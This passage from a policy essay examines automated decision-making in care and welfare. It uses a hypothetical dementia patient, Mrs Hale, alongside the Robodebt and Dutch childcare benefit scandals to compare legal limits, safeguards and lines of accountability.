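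Two months later, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework. It also described a regulator's check of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions, only four of which disclosed on their websites that they did so. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their use of such systems in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. People should then be able to find out more easily which agencies use these systems, but they won't learn from a general policy why a program refused their claim.

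It would have been better to settle the framework before Parliament authorised programs to exercise discretion in disability care. Whoever writes the framework will now have to accommodate that power or persuade Parliament to narrow it.

### The letter about Mrs Hale

The same letter about the care home could therefore have different legal effects depending on where Mrs Hale lived and what the social worker did with it.

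| Law | Nobody considers the case | The social worker decides, using the program's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental Capacity Act | The manager has no protection under section 5 | Lawful if she follows section 4 and reasonably believes the move is best |
| UK data-protection rules | Almost certainly unlawful, because the program used health data | The ban doesn't apply if her involvement is meaningful |
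| GDPR | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Depends on how strongly she draws on the draft |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk if the program also settles what care she can get | The same duties apply |
| Australian disability law | No power to choose her home, but programs may settle some funding matters | The program can advise her without special authority |

In the hardest case, which falls between the two columns, the social worker opens the letter, changes a date and signs it. In the UK, the council would point to her signature as human involvement, and the neighbour's lawyer would ask what she had done before signing. If she had visited Mrs Hale and consulted the family the week before, she might honestly say the program had written down a conclusion she had already reached. If she had never met Mrs Hale, her signature would count for little under either UK law.

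In Australia, Mrs Hale would be too old to join the disability scheme, but a younger woman with dementia could be in it. If she could not decide for herself where to live, a guardian or tribunal would decide under state law. But if the minister allowed automated decisions under the new planning sections, a decision tree might determine whether the scheme paid for someone to stay with her at night. If the scheme did not pay, a care home might be the only option left to her guardian.

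## What safeguards and lines of accountability do care systems need?

Legal limits protect people only if somebody enforces them. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed welfare debts for more than three years before a court case stopped it. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters for about 15 years. Both scandals concerned money rather than care, but official inquiries established in unusual detail which step was faulty, who warned about it and why the warnings failed.

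### Robodebt

Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the software often had only the tax office's total for a longer period, so it spread that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and send her a debt notice, although she was entitled to every payment. She would then have to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

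Officials had long compared the same records, but they investigated before claiming a debt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes the Robodebt scheme as little more than that process without the human investigation. The number of debts rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and refunds, write-offs and compensation came to about A$2.4 billion.

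Carney is not a neutral observer, because he sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals and ruled against averaging in 2017. He counts around 210 rulings against the method. Another 114 accepted it without considering the relevant law, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department appealed none of the rulings it lost and went on using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal's first-level hearings were private, whereas an appeal would have been public and could have invalidated the whole scheme.

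Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department had a practice of delaying the formal decision they needed before they could appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but left doubts about the scheme's legality out of the published reports. The royal commission later found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then. About four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews of people's earnings came after that point, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

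The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC eventually found serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials. One misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not have heard their key admissions. It made no corruption finding against Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. In a statement quoted in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, he argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. The present government, formed by his political opponents, holds that the ministers of the time bear ultimate responsibility.

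The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government. The framework would give people a clear path to review and an explanation in plain language, and would allow outside experts to examine the rules and algorithms. The report also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. Three years later, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, was still calling for compulsory audits and an independent regulator, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

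### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office could reclaim it later. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and sometimes demanded the full benefit back because of a tiny mistake. A mother who could not prove that she had paid her small share of the nursery's bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit.

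Software helped the Dutch tax office choose whom to check, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the office's risk model had unlawfully treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But people chose the all-or-nothing rule. "They were not automated decisions," a witness told the parliamentary inquiry, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). A fairer model would have spared some parents, but the tax office would have sent the same ruinous repayment demands to others.

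The national ombudsman had criticised the harsh policy in several reports since 2010, with little effect. NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports the first inquiry's finding that judges upheld a strictness the law did not necessarily require. The highest administrative court changed its reading of the law only in October 2019, though the legislation had not changed.

One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned, and their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000. Their two daughters went into care. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Some of those families may have had other problems, so the figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

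The first inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and formed another government. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, a second inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice. The second inquiry recommended, among other things, letting Dutch judges test laws against the constitution, which they may not do now.

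### From debts to care

Mistakes about care need catching sooner than mistakes about debts, because a government can refund a debt years late, with interest, but can't undo a winter Mrs Hale spent without help to wash, or return her to her house if she has sold it. Mistakes about care can also be harder to prove, since a payslip shows what someone earned but no document shows where Mrs Hale ought to live.

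However, errors could easily survive in care the same way. An agency may save money through a mistake that the people it harms can't recognise, and may correct it only for the few who complain. People with dementia are probably even less likely to appeal than benefit claimants. If a council's formula got 200 people's care wrong each year and, as under Robodebt, one wrong result in 2,000 reached a tribunal, the tribunal would see a case about once in ten years.

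### Before the system decides anything

An agency should first publish which step it is automating and why. For example, a council might state that software adds up the points for Mrs Hale's care budget, and that a social worker decides where she will live. Writing this down exposes assumptions. Anyone who had done casual work would have seen the error in "We assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight." But publicity alone is weak protection. On Carney's account, every interested Australian knew by March 2018 that a crude automated method had produced the debts, and the scheme lasted another 20 months.

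The agency should then validate the system by testing its results against what happened in past cases, before using it on anyone. Officials could have tried averaging on a few hundred old cases in which staff had already obtained payslips. Their departments also held data showing that claimants' earnings fluctuated. No model passed the trial in English children's services, which shows how useful such a test can be. An agency could test a care-funding formula first against the cost of plans that experienced assessors had drawn up, then against how people fared on the money. But validation would not have saved the Dutch parents from the repayment rule, which would still have applied even if the model had been very good at finding people who had made small mistakes.

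An impact assessment is a broader check on who the system could harm, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the harm. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a long questionnaire and publish the result. The score from their answers places the system at one of four levels. At the top two, where harm is likely to be hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision. A system that chose where Mrs Hale lived would presumably belong at one of those two levels.

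The department scores itself, though, and can cut its risk score by 15 per cent by reporting enough precautions. A system at 55 per cent would drop to about 47, below the 50 per cent line between the second and third levels, and would no longer need a human to make the final decision. The directive also doesn't cover most home care, which the provinces run. There is little evidence that such assessments prevent harm, and Carney notes serious doubts that they lead to any remedy. He also thinks governments are unlikely to announce or pilot a big savings measure in advance. Robodebt supports his view, since an official misled colleagues at the stage when an assessment would have taken place. The royal commission wanted legal advice attached to new proposals. The government preferred summaries, which are shorter but depend on the writer's honesty.

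A public register puts these documents in one place, where journalists, charities and lawyers can look for systems that affect many people. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how humans are involved. The standard became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Departments have added more since, but councils still don't have to take part, so the register may not include the tool that sets Mrs Hale's budget. Australian agencies publish separate statements with no common portal, and Carney cites a 2026 evaluation that found patchy compliance.

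### When it decides about Mrs Hale

Notice lets people know that software took part in a decision about them, and reasons help them spot mistakes. After the royal commission, Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still gave little information about how the debt arose. A useful letter about Mrs Hale's care would list the recorded answers, the points for each, and how far she was from the next level. Her daughter could then see "cooks for herself: yes" and object. The evidence that such letters help is mostly indirect, but an agency could test them cheaply by sending two versions and counting the genuine errors that families report.

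Even a well-written letter isn't much use to Mrs Hale if she can't understand it. The royal commission recommended that staff mark a person's record when circumstances make it hard for them to respond, and that these markers should not expire automatically. For a woman with dementia, the marker should also trigger a copy of the letter to someone who can act on it.

Someone close to the case needs the power to override the result. Robodebt removed the human, which the royal commission called "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In the Dutch scandal, officials were present but applied the rule as if they had no choice. The power to override therefore has to extend to the outcome, as the Ombudsman recommended for Australian aged care. The Allegheny screeners, who often departed from wrong scores, are the best evidence that overrides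 can work. Workers should record which fact the system missed, so that a manager can distinguish repeated overrides for the same sound reason from unrelated hunches.

If the family still disagrees, they need a reviewer who can replace the decision. In Australia's merits review, a tribunal considers the facts afresh and decides as if it were the original official. This is much stronger than checking whether staff followed the procedure. It worked for many of the people who reached it under Robodebt, but each win helped only one person. Since 2024, a new tribunal has been able to publish its important welfare rulings and refer recurring problems to ministers and department heads. Agencies that receive a referral must report within three months on what they have done.

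Early results are mixed. After a 2024 ruling that a department seemed to have allocated someone's earnings to the wrong fortnights, the department fairly promptly suspended recovery of similar debts. But tribunals review only the cases people bring, and those cases did not reveal that another system had been unlawfully cutting off unemployment payments since April 2022.

Many people who need care can't challenge a decision themselves, so somebody has to do it for them. In England, a council that plans to move a person who lacks capacity into a care home for more than eight weeks must normally instruct an independent mental capacity advocate if there is no suitable relative or friend to consult. The advocate can meet the person in private, read relevant records and challenge the decision. Mrs Hale has a daughter and a neighbour, so she probably wouldn't qualify. She might instead get an advocate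 under the Care Act if the council thought her daughter, who wants her to go into a care home, was the wrong person to help her argue for going home.

The most convincing evidence that advocacy works comes from cases supported by legal aid lawyers. In Victoria Legal Aid's first case against the Australian government, the department cancelled the debt before a judge could rule. Legal Aid then helped Deanna Amato bring a second case, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. Few families would have had the money and patience to do that alone. A court also ruled against the Arkansas formula after a legal aid lawyer sued. These cases don't show how often ordinary advocates change a decision, but without free lawyers both systems would probably have run for longer.

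### Watching the results

An agency should monitor how often staff override the system, in which direction, and for whom. It should also compare results between groups, which could reveal patterns like Allegheny's higher scores for disabled people's households. Complaints and appeals the agency loses are warning signs too. The royal commission wanted Australia's social services department to have a system for alerting its head to significant tribunal decisions.

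Complaints don't reveal errors that people never report, so the agency also needs to recheck cases at random. If 5 per cent of results are wrong, 60 random cases have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance is only about 45 per cent, so finding no errors in 60 cases doesn't prove that the system is sound. Reviewers must recheck cases without seeing the original result, or automation bias may lead them to miss the errors.

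Internal checks depend on an agency's willingness to find fault with itself. An independent auditor has less reason to overlook faults, but needs honest information. In 2017, the Ombudsman had strong powers but did not use them fully, and an official misled the office. A 2025 law requires agencies and their staff to assist the Ombudsman. The later report on aged care suggests that an outside investigator can find problems an agency has missed or played down, although it was published a year after the system began. Australia's national auditor lists the aged-care assessment system only as something it "could" examine (ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*).

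These safeguards only help if somebody can stop the system. The best person is a named official who is not responsible for delivering the savings and who has written grounds for acting, such as an error rate above a set limit in the random checks. Robodebt could have been stopped overnight without harming any claimant, because it only took money from people. If a council switches off a care formula, however, people still need their carers the next morning, so the council has to continue existing care and have staff who can assess new cases by hand.

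After that, the agency has to find everyone the fault affected. The files did not mark which cases involved Robodebt. To count the tribunal cases, staff had to search by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings, and it was not feasible to do the same for internal reviews. A record of which software version produced each result would have avoided this at little cost. Even when the agency finds the people affected, correction may come too late. By early 2024, among 722 Dutch families who had asked for help after losing children to care, 30 had won longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were home.

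### Who answers for what

The Australian Human Rights Commission holds that responsibility stays with the public institutions that design and implement these systems (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). This is right as a starting point, and it matters where outside organisations do the work, as they do in Australian aged-care assessment under contracts worth A$1.5 billion. But a fair way to divide responsibility among the many people within an institution is to ask what each could have known and changed.

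| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minister or elected council | Whether to automate, the budget, the legal powers | Approving a system without evidence that it is lawful and tested, or ignoring warnings |
| Agency or council managers | Testing, staff time, records, correction | Errors that reasonable checks would have found, and failing to reopen similar cases |
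| Supplier | Design, code, technical documents | Faults in the software, limits it concealed, and failing to report errors it discovers |
| Front-line worker | What she asks, records and is free to change | Careless or dishonest work within those limits |

If Mrs Hale's budget is too low because the code mishandles one of her conditions, the supplier should answer for the fault and the council for not testing the code. If it is too low because the social worker knew about the night on the kitchen floor and didn't record it, the mistake is mainly the social worker's. If the form had nowhere to record it, the managers who approved the form share the blame. Whoever is at fault, the council should correct the budget at once and settle any dispute with its supplier later.

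Morrison's defence is partly persuasive, because a minister can't check every calculation. But a minister can ask to see the legal advice and the test results. Most of the blame should move to officials if they mislead him when he asks, but not if he never asks.

Blame often falls on the person nearest to a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame,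 though the designers had given them a misleading light.

Social workers are in a similar position when they must correct AI-written notes but no one has settled what an adequate check involves. So is an Australian assessor who has to explain to an angry family a funding level he could not change. Under Robodebt, there was often no official between the system and the claimant, who had to disprove the system's calculations or pay.

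The idea can also be misused as an excuse. A worker who had two hours, the full file and the authority to depart from a score should answer for not reading the summary, rather than blame the software. She isn't responsible for a design she couldn't change, but she should report the problems she sees in it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was unfair. The royal commission later recommended that management set up proper processes for reviewing and answering staff feedback. Without such processes, a warning like hers doesn't protect claimants.

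### Cost, delay and gaming

These safeguards cost money that a council could spend on carers. Few systems will fail as badly as Robodebt, so its A$2.4 billion doesn't justify every safeguard for every tool. Safeguards should be stronger where people stand to lose more, and a tool that schedules home visits doesn't need a tribunal. Some safeguards are also cheaper than they sound. Rechecking 60 people's care at three hours each would take 180 hours, or about five weeks of one assessor's time. Small councils could share the cost of validating a tool they all buy, provided that each then checks it on its own residents.

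Delay is a more serious objection, since people can come to harm while they wait. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. Requiring a second signature on every result would lengthen the queue. But most of the checks described above apply to the whole system, and an agency can do them before launch or alongside normal work. In a disputed case, it could start the care the formula allows on the first day while the dispute over the rest continues. A move into a care home should wait for the review unless the delay would be dangerous, because a move is much harder to reverse than an extra visit.

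The third worry is that people will game rules they can read. A family might learn which answers lead to more hours, and an assessor might help them. Carney argues that transparency in welfare should be unqualified, including access to the code on request. That is easier to accept for a care formula than for a fraud detector, where someone could use the rules to avoid being caught. A council can check whether Mrs Hale needs help with cooking by watching her make lunch. Honest families probably also outnumber dishonest ones, and they need the rules to find mistakes.

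Agencies game safeguards as well. They can put off a formal decision so that nobody can appeal, or settle a strong case before it sets an example. The 2024 reforms stopped some of these tactics, but second-level welfare hearings, which used to be public, are now private. A manager who has to report the override rate can also keep it low by making overrides unpleasant. Auditors would miss this if they only read the override forms. They would do better to pick some cases in which nobody objected and send a new assessor to visit.
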